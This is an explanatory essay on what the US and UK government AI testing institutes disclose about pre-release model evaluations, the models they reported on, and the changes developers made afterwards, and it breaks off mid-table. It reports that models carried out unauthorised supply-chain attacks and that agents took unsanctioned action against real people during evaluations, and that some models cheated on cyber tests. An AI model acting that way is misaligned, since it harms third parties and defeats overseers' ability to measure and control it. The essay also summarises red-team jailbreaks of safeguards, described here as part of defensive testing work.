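# What governments disclose about pre-release AI testing: the models tested and the changes developers made

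## What is there to disclose when a government tests an AI model before release?

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests an AI model before the developer releases it to the public. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a government body in each country does some of this testing. These bodies look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. They also try to get past the model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or filters on its inputs and outputs. Neither body licenses models. Developers give the testers access by agreement and decide for themselves what to release and when.

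Officials in these bodies therefore know things about widely used products that few people outside the companies know, and they give the companies much of their criticism in private. What a government owes the public about this work depends partly on which facts about a test somebody wrote down and who holds those records.

### The two testing bodies

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper presented to Parliament, argued that states should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025; UK AISI here refers to it under either name. The institute says it has more than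 100 technical staff, and DSIT's research spending plans (2025) allotted it £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30.

The American body also began as an AI Safety Institute, which followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and made the centre industry's main point of contact in government for testing. In autumn 2026 the name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According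 to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, President Trump had signed an order in late September telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". CAISI here means the centre under all three names.

By November 2026, CAISI had no permanent head and a budget about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, said it needs close to $100 million a year. Lack of money may explain a thin technical report, but a list of the models tested would cost almost nothing to write.

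Both bodies depend on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the American institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, providing for access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute said in NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, that it also planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. A Commerce spokesperson said at the time, in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. Microsoft has also announced an agreement on the British side, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*,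 which describes new and expanded partnerships with both governments.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the May agreements, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced unreleased models. It names none of those models. Because the agreements also cover testing after release and other research, the total does not show how many of the evaluations were pre-deployment tests.

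### One test, step by step

UK AISI described its procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post about its first year. The American announcements add some details of CAISI's practice.

The work begins before the developer hands anything over. UK AISI cannot test every model, and the AI Safety Institute (2024) said in its policy on evaluations that it chose models by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. The testers then write a plan and a draft of their report. The plan covers the routes to harm they have in mind, the tasks, the scoring, the methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the kind of headline claim they expect to make. UK AISI compares this to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing a method before seeing the data. The institute keeps the plan and the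 draft in its own files. An outsider who had them could check whether a published result answers the testers' original question.

A government can also disclose what access it had to the model. UK AISI wants both the model that the company plans to deploy and a "helpful only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk regularly with the company's own testers, including about their internal results. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards too, as NIST has acknowledged. The developer and the government both know which version was shared, but UK AISI's files may not show it plainly because the institute gives each main company and each pre-deployment exercise its own code name. Anyone searching its correspondence for a product's name could miss the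 test altogether.

How long testing takes depends on the results. In the lightest tier, automated tests run for a few days, and the whole process, including quality checks and reporting, takes one to two weeks. If the results suggest a worrying jump in ability, the testers move to one or two weeks of partly manual work and then, if needed, to several weeks of intensive examination. For chemistry and biology, UK AISI asks the model open-ended questions and has another language model grade the answers against experts' marking guides. For cyber abilities, it often uses "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Sometimes it compares people working with the model to people working with ordinary tools such as web search.

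Testers check a model's safeguards by repeatedly trying to break them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) opens with four UK AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The institute's red team, which simulates attacks, also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot in about six hours.

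The testing produces transcripts, scores and notes, which the testing body holds. It may hold the only full copy. UK AISI, for example, asks companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests, so that developers cannot learn the questions.

Records of American tests may be held in more places. The May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's role as leading unclassified evaluations, so another agency may well keep the results of the classified ones. Some records could also move to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which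 relayed a report by The Information, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the centre. Three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and report to them. If their files move with them, the change matters for disclosure, because American records law does not treat all offices alike.

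The testers aim to report their findings to the company before it deploys the model. Both sides then have the feedback, which UK AISI does not warrant to be accurate. Xander Davies, who leads the British red team, told The New York Times that the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us." A government could use that reply to tell the public what a developer changed. The developer has the fuller record of its response, including the engineering work and its reasons for leaving other things unchanged.

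Finally, the developer releases, delays or withholds the model. The developer usually publishes a system card with a release, which is a document that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Government testers may examine the model again after release.

### The five items

From these records a government could disclose five things about any test:

- the model and version, meaning which model the testers had, in what state and when;
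- the methods, including what they tested for, how long they took and what access they had;
- the findings on the model's abilities and safeguards, with the testers' degree of confidence;
- the changes made afterwards to the model, its safeguards or its release plan, whether or not the test caused them;
- the requested changes declined, which are those that the testing body asked for and the developer did not make.

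The fourth item deliberately does not specify whether the testing caused the change. A developer may have planned a new filter weeks before the government's testers found the gap it closes. "The company strengthened its filters after government testing" would then be true, but it would not show that the testing had any effect. To show cause, a government would need to publish dates or the developer's reply to the finding. Even without that evidence, the change is worth disclosing because people can then see how the model they can use differs from the one officials examined.

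### Why a model's name is not enough

The tested and released versions of a model can differ in several ways, some of which follow from good testing practice. Testers use a helpful-only model, which is not meant for public release, to learn what the underlying system could do if someone removed its refusals, not whether those refusals work. If a government reported that a model "gave detailed help with a cyberattack", readers would need to know whether the safeguards were on, because only then would the finding show that the safeguards had failed. Otherwise, it would describe a danger that the safeguards have to contain.

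Companies tend to finish their models shortly before release, which leaves testers little time, so UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on earlier "proxy" models that are sufficiently similar to the final one. It says that how to define "similar" is an open scientific question. The product also keeps changing after release. The institute lists web search, links to other software and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the additions that could justify a new test.

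The test itself can also make the released model differ from the tested one, because the developer may fix weaknesses that the testers find. Unless someone independent tests the fixes, the government's findings will be out of date on release day, and nobody outside the developer will know how well the fixes work.

A model's name can mislead readers about which version was tested. The AI Security Institute lists a joint US-UK evaluation from late 2024 of Anthropic's "upgraded" Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released another model called Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few months earlier, so only the word "upgraded" distinguishes the two. A usable disclosure of the model tested would give the exact version identifier, the dates of testing, which safeguards were active, what tools the model had, and whether the testers saw the final version.

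### Findings, recommendations, requests and conditions

A finding is a statement about the model, for instance that its filter missed a certain kind of question about pathogens. A recommendation adds advice, such as widening the filter. In a request, the testing body asks the developer to make a particular change and expects an answer. Under a binding condition, the developer may not release the model until it has complied.

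UK AISI cannot impose conditions. Its 2024 policy described it as a "secondary check" with no responsibility for release decisions, and it is still not a regulator. CAISI also works by agreement, and NIST referred to "voluntary product improvements". The White House's separate arrangement for reviewing models, made under a June 2026 executive order, is voluntary as well.

A government body that cannot block a release can still ask for changes, and it may have some influence because it knows about attacks the developer has not seen and may publish what it found. The government is also a customer. NIST lists a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. A buyer can require changes as a condition of purchase, even when no official has the power to require them before release.

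It is harder to establish whether the testers do ask for changes. The official descriptions speak mostly of "feedback", which can mean findings, recommendations or requests. UK AISI wants regular technical discussions with companies before and during a test, and a suggestion made on a call may never be written down. This matters for the fifth item, because "declined" means something only if the testing body recorded what it asked for and what the developer answered. A government whose testers had only ever passed on findings could truthfully announce that no developer had declined a request, and the public would learn nothing from it. A developer may also fix the weakness another way, or promise the change for the next version, and nobody can say whether that counts as a refusal without the wording of the original request.

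### Who has a claim to the information

In its 2023 founding paper, UK AISI promised to share its findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public. A few months later, its policy was to publish only a "select portion" of results. CAISI's published list of tasks does not include reporting its results to the public. The case for a duty to the public therefore rests less on explicit promises than on ordinary accountability, because people pay for the testing and live with the risks it examines. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that decisions of this consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

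Legislators also have a claim to this information, because they fund the testing and decide whether voluntary testing is enough. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from a group of House members, urged appropriators to fund NIST's AI work fully and cited the $10 million for CAISI. Legislators could judge what that money buys only if they knew whether the tests changed anything. They can also receive confidential details that a public report would have to leave out.

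Allied governments already get some of this information. The British and American bodies work together under a memorandum of understanding, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an account of the British institute, describes the partnership with Washington as "very robust" and based on the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network. Allies can keep what they share secret from both publics, so this sharing doesn't help anyone else on the list.

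Users have the most practical interest in disclosure. A hospital or software firm that builds on a model wants to know which weaknesses remain in the version it runs. A general statement that officials tested a model with that name will not help it much.

The developer's own account cannot replace the government's for all these people, even though system cards are often long and the developer knows its model better than any visiting tester. The British government founded its institute partly because outsiders could not verify companies' evaluations of their own models, and because those evaluations followed no common standard. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created it, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". If the public learns of the government's findings only through the developer, the company chooses which of them to pass on, and a reader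 of the system card cannot tell whether the government found no problem or the company left the result out. The developer also lacks some of the facts. UK AISI keeps its full methods from the companies it tests, and a developer may not know what officials told other agencies or allies about its model. A company also cannot answer for the officials' own conduct, such as whether they asked for a repair and what they did if the company refused.

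## Which models have governments said they tested, and what did they report?

Neither government publishes a list of the models it has tested. The public information is spread across separate reports and blog posts. The longest explain each method and give error bars for the scores, while the vaguest summarize two years of tests as general trends.

### The published reports

UK AISI was testing unreleased models by early 2024. In its *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair wrote that the institute had tested a frontier model before deployment and would share more "in due course", but did not name the model. The institute published its first results the same day, from a separate exercise on five publicly available models, which it labelled by colour instead of name.

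US AISI (as CAISI was then called) and UK AISI published fuller joint technical reports on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and on OpenAI's o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In the same period, US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore AISI ran Meta's Llama-3.1 405B through three standard public benchmarks to practise joint testing rather than to produce new findings about the model.

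CAISI has published reports on Chinese models since it was refounded in June 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to do so, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the first report. CAISI reported on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) in May 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and the joint British-American assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July.

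UK AISI continued to name American models in 2026, publishing blog posts on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In the Astra post, it reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

The table below sets out the reports. For UK AISI's posts since November 2025, it follows the institute's own one-sentence summaries.

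| Model | Published by | Before or after release | Methods described | Main findings | Developer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models under colour names | UK AISI, May 2024 | After | Tests of cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards | Some knowledge with harmful uses; basic jailbreaks beat the safeguards | None reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US AISI and UK AISI, Nov 2024 | Before | Question sets, agent tasks, expert probing, jailbreaks | Cyber scores near those of existing models; safeguards routinely beaten | Findings sent before release; no reply reported |
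| OpenAI o1 | US AISI and UK AISI, Dec 2024 | Before | Question sets, agent tasks, expert probing | Mostly level with existing models; better at cryptography challenges | Findings sent before release; no reply reported |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | NIST, Sept 2025 | After | 19 benchmarks, public and private | Behind US models; R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak | None reported |
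| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | UK AISI, Nov 2025 | Before, for Opus 4.5 | Alignment tests | None in summary | None in summary |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, Dec 2025 | After | Eight benchmarks; censorship questions in four languages | Best Chinese model at its release, behind leading US models | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI, spring 2026 | Not in summary | Capture-the-flag tasks; simulated attacks | Large improvement on multi-step attacks | None in summary |
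| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, spring 2026 | Not in summary | Cyber tasks; simulated attacks | Second model to finish one simulated attack from start to end | None in summary |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | After | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public | About eight months behind leading US models | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | After | Tests of capabilities, hijacking and safeguards | Probably the best open-weight model at its release; never refused exploit tasks | None reported |
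| Kimi K3 | NIST, July 2026 (joint) | After release, before its weights were due | One exploit benchmark; one simulated network | Well behind leading US models; finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, Sept 2026 | Not in summary | Simulations | More unauthorised attacks than earlier OpenAI models | None in summary |

The last column is nearly empty. The institutes sent the findings of their two joint 2024 reports to Anthropic and OpenAI before release but published nothing about the companies' replies, so evidence of what the companies changed has to come from other sources.

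### A full report: Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI identified the model by the version name that Anthropic gives programmers, claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, so it is clear which product they meant, even though they gave its release date as October 22 in one place and October 10 in another. But they tested a pre-deployment version and warned that an updated one might give different results. These details don't show whether Anthropic changed the model between the test and the release.

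The institutes described their procedure in enough detail for another laboratory to build something similar. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on separate practice tasks, reviewed the results by hand and fixed technical problems that were limiting the model's performance. Then they ran the full set. In the agent tasks, where the model acts on a computer instead of only answering questions, the testers' software sent the model a description of the task, the tools it could use and a record of its steps so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual machine and sent back the output. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The institutes also listed errors they corrected after the full run, such as a Python tool that timed out.

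UK AISI reported that the model solved 36% of tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", against 29% for the best comparison model. Both figures are the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts (Pass@10). According to the technical report, there were only 14 tasks at this level, so the new model's lead comes to about one task.

The institutes said they calculated the uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. If each task counts only as solved or unsolved, the standard error for the new model is √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 14), or about 13 percentage points, nearly twice the lead. On the 40 public cyber challenges that CAISI used, the new model scored slightly lower, 32.5% against 35%, which is also a difference of one task.

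The shorter web version, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, gives the 36% and the 29% with a general caution that small differences may fall within the margins of error, but it omits the number of apprentice tasks. Someone who read only this version could reasonably conclude that the new model was better at hacking, and couldn't work out how little the figures support that.

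A full report also shows what the testers left out. UK AISI listed nine cyber skills that matter for judging risk and said it had not tested three of them: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), writing malicious code, and knowledge of critical national infrastructure. Its difficulty scale runs up to the skills of a well-resourced state, but no task went beyond the level of an individual expert.

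The published biology results are less complete. CAISI used five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had software for handling gene sequences. It did much worse than the experts on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. CAISI acknowledged that it had tested research skills and not knowledge of biological weapons, which is the more alarming subject. UK AISI withheld all its biology findings "at this time".

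CAISI tested the model's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and most of them worked. UK AISI added some of its own and found that it could routinely get past the safeguards. In their joint report, the two institutes warn readers not to take the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

### What the o1 report adds

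US AISI and UK AISI tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and cautioned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. They disclosed that the tested version lacked some of the safety measures OpenAI planned for the public version. Their report has no section on safeguards, so it doesn't show how well the released product resists misuse.

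Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the tests and gave opinions on how the results might carry over to real attacks. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* mentions that experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology.

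The two published accounts of o1 differ on one result. In the technical report, o1 solved 46% of UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, the same as the best comparison model. In the web summary, o1 solved 36% and the comparison model still solved 46%. One of the o1 figures is presumably a mistake. NIST updated the summary page in February 2025, but the page doesn't explain the discrepancy. Outsiders could notice it because the institutes had published both documents.

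OpenAI said in its system card for o1 that the two institutes had evaluated a version of the model, but that their evaluations were "not included in this report". Without the government report, the public would have known that a test took place but not the results.

### A short post: Kimi K3

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on July 23, 2026, one week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the company planned to release the weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it privately. Publishing quickly was an advantage because a government warning is more useful before the weights are on thousands of computers.

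The testers used two cyber tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that gives the model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The second test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

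ExploitBench is public, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can repeat the first test. For the second test, NIST reported the number of attempts and the limit on how much text the model could generate, which was 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The limit matters because UK AISI had found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears. The testers also acknowledged that their network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. They gave Kimi K3's overall score a wider margin of error than the others because it rested on a single benchmark.

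The comparison with American models is harder to check. In the text, the testers call them only "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and give averages without saying how many models went into each. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the results don't show whether these would have stopped an attacker. The safeguards on the Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

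NIST gave the ExploitBench score of GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model, as 24% in its Kimi K3 post, but CAISI had put it at 21.4%, give or take 0.9, two weeks earlier. The testers may have changed the settings or the scoring between the two reports, but the post does not address the difference. It also does not mention whether anyone checked the model's successes for cheating, which UK AISI had reported finding in all its cyber capability evaluations two days before. Outsiders could look into both points if they had the transcripts.

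### American results in reports on Chinese models

Some of the American government's most specific published figures on American models appear in its reports on Chinese ones. In the appendix to its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI gave these results on ExploitBench, with the American models' system-level safeguards switched off:

| Model | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 1.1 |
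| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 0.9 |

CAISI published how well three named American products build working cyberattacks, which suggests that such figures are not always too sensitive to release.

In the same assessment, CAISI also compared the models' safeguards. For this it used the public versions of Opus and GPT-5.5, with the developers' filters on, and found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models. The comparison shows buyers which of the models is safer in this respect, but CAISI did not design it to examine the American models. CAISI doesn't say whether it tested them before release, what it told Anthropic and OpenAI, or whether either company responded. The assessment is dated July 8, but CAISI must have written at least part of it later, because the text includes Z.ai's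 market value as of July 17.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models show that it can disclose test results to a high standard within weeks. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro compares CAISI's results with the developer's own. According to DeepSeek's figures, the model matched American models that were about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI said it had fixed its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them to suit the result. American developers also publish their own scores, and readers might well want the same check on those.

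### How many tests have no report?

NIST announced on May 5, 2026 that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that "remain unreleased". The reports that can be found all concern models that their developers had released by the time the report came out, so they cannot include the evaluations of unreleased models. They therefore don't support the claim in some secondary accounts that CAISI published all 40 evaluations, and NIST did not make that claim in its announcement.

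By that date CAISI had published five reports on named models. Two were about American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and three were about Chinese ones. The size of the gap depends on what NIST meant by an evaluation:

| What counts as a published evaluation | Found by May 5, 2026 | Left unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on American models only | 2 | More than 38 |
| All five reports | 5 | More than 35 |
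| Each main model in those reports | 7 | More than 33 |
| Every model that CAISI named as tested, including comparisons and the Llama exercise | 19 | More than 21 |

There is a good case for the first row. NIST's words "such evaluations" follow a sentence about agreements with developers, and CAISI needed no agreement to test open-weight Chinese models. For its GLM-5.2 report, it downloaded the Chinese models from a public website and ran them on its own servers. If the 40 includes only evaluations done under agreements, it excludes the reports on Chinese models. The last row is the most generous reasonable count, since it treats a single line in a comparison table as a report, but it still leaves more than half of the evaluations unaccounted for.

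CAISI published two more reports in July, on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but NIST's announcement predates them, so they can't be compared with the total it gave. There are now seven published reports, two on American models and five on Chinese ones, covering two American and seven Chinese models in all. Both reports on American models date from 2024, before CAISI stopped publishing reports on American models.

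These counts are uncertain because one evaluation could mean a single test, a whole exercise on one model, or a repeat of an earlier exercise on a newer version. CAISI built the trend chart in its DeepSeek V4 Pro report from the scores of 35 models. If each of those counted as an evaluation, much of the total of 40 could be routine benchmarking of public models, and the number of secret pre-deployment tests could be small. The counts could also leave out a published report. NIST's own list of CAISI news, as of June 2026, omits the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation and the May agreements, although NIST had published both.

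The British figures show a similar gap between the models tested and those with published results. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament that UK AISI had tested over 30 models from leading companies, some before release and some after. He gave the figure in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to a question about mandatory testing. By then the institute had published results for three named models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Llama-3.1) and for the five under colour names. More than 22 models therefore had no report of their own, although a few of them appear as comparisons and some may feature in the institute's research papers.

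Since then UK AISI has named more models than CAISI has, including more American ones. The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI, because several of the British posts cover only one subject, such as cyber abilities. If such a post doesn't mention other tests, readers can't tell whether UK AISI also tested how much the model could help with biological weapons, or whether there are results to ask for. In December 2024, by contrast, UK AISI said it was withholding its biology results, so readers knew they existed.

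### What anonymous and combined results hide

Anonymous results still have some use. In May 2024 UK AISI told the public that even basic jailbreaks worked on models already in wide use. That finding mattered more than the models' names to a legislator deciding whether to trust companies' safeguards. Anonymity may also have made the results easier to publish, since no company's product would be named at the bottom of a government ranking.

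It helps users much less. Someone who had built a service on one of the five models could not tell whether it was the one with the weakest safeguards. The public also cannot follow the models over time. If UK AISI tested a later version of the "green" model and found its safeguards improved, nobody outside could connect the two results, so the company would get no credit for the repair. A company that left a fault in place would also avoid blame.

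The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 goes further by combining test results across models. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report draws on two years of testing to identify trends in cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. The government gave "transparency" as one of its reasons for publishing. A combined report is probably the best way to show that AI systems are getting more capable, because readers would otherwise have to read all the reports on individual models to see the trend.

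Averages can hide the cases that matter most to users, though. Suppose testers need ten hours to break the safeguards of each of nine models and ten minutes to break those of a tenth. The average is still about nine hours, and people who use the tenth model get no warning. The factsheet also says that UK AISI's findings "are used to strengthen model safeguards in partnership with AI companies". It gives no model, finding or date, so outsiders can't check the claim against any specific case.

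A combined score has a related weakness even where the testing body names the models. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI rated models with a method from educational testing, treating them as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability and difficulty are equal, the probability is one half. CAISI found the values that best fitted all the results and put them on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, it should succeed about 93% of the time.

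The combined score summarizes general ability neatly but is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so a model could rise in the rankings by getting better at mathematics while its hacking skills stayed the same. CAISI avoided this problem for four models by printing their results on each benchmark next to the combined score. It did not print benchmark results there for the other models used in its trend chart.

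### No list of tests, or of models not tested

UK AISI keeps an index of its blog posts, and NIST's page on CAISI describes the centre's duties and links to news. Neither page lists the models that the body has tested or those it asked to test but did not get.

When a major model comes out and no government report follows, outsiders can't tell why. The testers may never have asked for the model, or the developer may have refused or handed it over too late. The testers may also have examined it thoroughly and not published the results. This gap matters because a refusal would be important evidence about whether voluntary testing works.

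Sometimes a test becomes known through a source other than a government report. UK AISI's index has no report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024, but a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, discusses the institute's access to it. The joint report that November includes the model only as a comparison for its successor.

UK AISI's index includes no ordinary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. In 2026, however, the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack in the incident. The institute deserves credit for being open about a failure in its own testing, but it has not published a report on what the evaluation was meant to find out.

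## What is known about changes developers made, or declined to make, after testing?

Most of what the public knows about changes made after testing comes from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic published the two most detailed accounts on the same day, September 12, 2025, and both governments referred readers to the companies' websites. NIST said the posts described "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations". The UK AI Security Institute said they outlined how it and CAISI help companies find and repair weaknesses. NIST therefore endorsed the claim that government testing had caused the changes, but the companies chose which changes to describe.

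More became public in June 2026, when the American government intervened in the release of models from both companies. Those cases involve release plans as well as safeguards, and much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that can operate websites and software on a user's behalf. OpenAI explained in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. The product was therefore already public when CAISI found its flaws.

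CAISI's team found two security flaws, which it first thought were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI itself. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time.

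OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report but did not mention a retest. CAISI already had a working attack with a known success rate, so a retest would have meant running the same attack on the repaired product and publishing the new rate next to the old one.

### OpenAI's biological safeguards

From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of new safeguards, helpful-only models, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that detect dangerous conversations. It also switched off individual safeguards so that the testers could examine the others. They met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. Each time UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and UK AISI attacked it again.

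UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. According to OpenAI, some led to engineering repairs, others to changes in how it enforced its policies or to further training of its filters. For example, OpenAI corrected product settings that had let harmful material through without triggering any check. It also improved its monitors using a set of universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many harmful requests) that UK AISI had found.

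These safeguards were tested repeatedly, so there is better evidence for these repairs than for the one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reported UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak would have set off many warnings. But OpenAI gave no success rates for the first and last rounds, and it did not say how many of the reports led to a change. It said only that it had "triaged" them, or sorted them by urgency, which does not show that it fixed the weaknesses.

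### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen users' messages and the model's answers. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before release, and they found weaknesses both before and after the models came out.

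Anthropic patched flaws in early versions that had let attackers bypass the filters completely. When the testers produced a more sophisticated universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. It also improved the filters' ability to recognize disguised harmful requests. The testers had recently built an automated system for refining attacks, and when Anthropic published its account, it was still using the resulting jailbreak to improve its safeguards.

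In its post, Anthropic did not say which government found which weakness, so a British legislator could not use it to judge what UK AISI had achieved. Anthropic kept giving both governments' testing bodies its latest systems, and they may well have retested the fixes, but the company published no results for any of the fixes.

In a related case, Anthropic worked on nuclear safeguards with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, and with the Energy Department's laboratories. The company presents this work as a partnership to build a new protection, not as a repair that followed a test.

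### Did the tests cause the changes?

When a developer makes a change after a government test, it may have already planned that change. Other testing could also have prompted some of the changes OpenAI made in its work on biological safeguards, because OpenAI had put the same safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns.

Different records would support each explanation:

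| Explanation for a change | Evidence that would support it | What OpenAI gave in its post |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had already planned it | A dated plan or work order from before UK AISI's report | No dates for individual changes |
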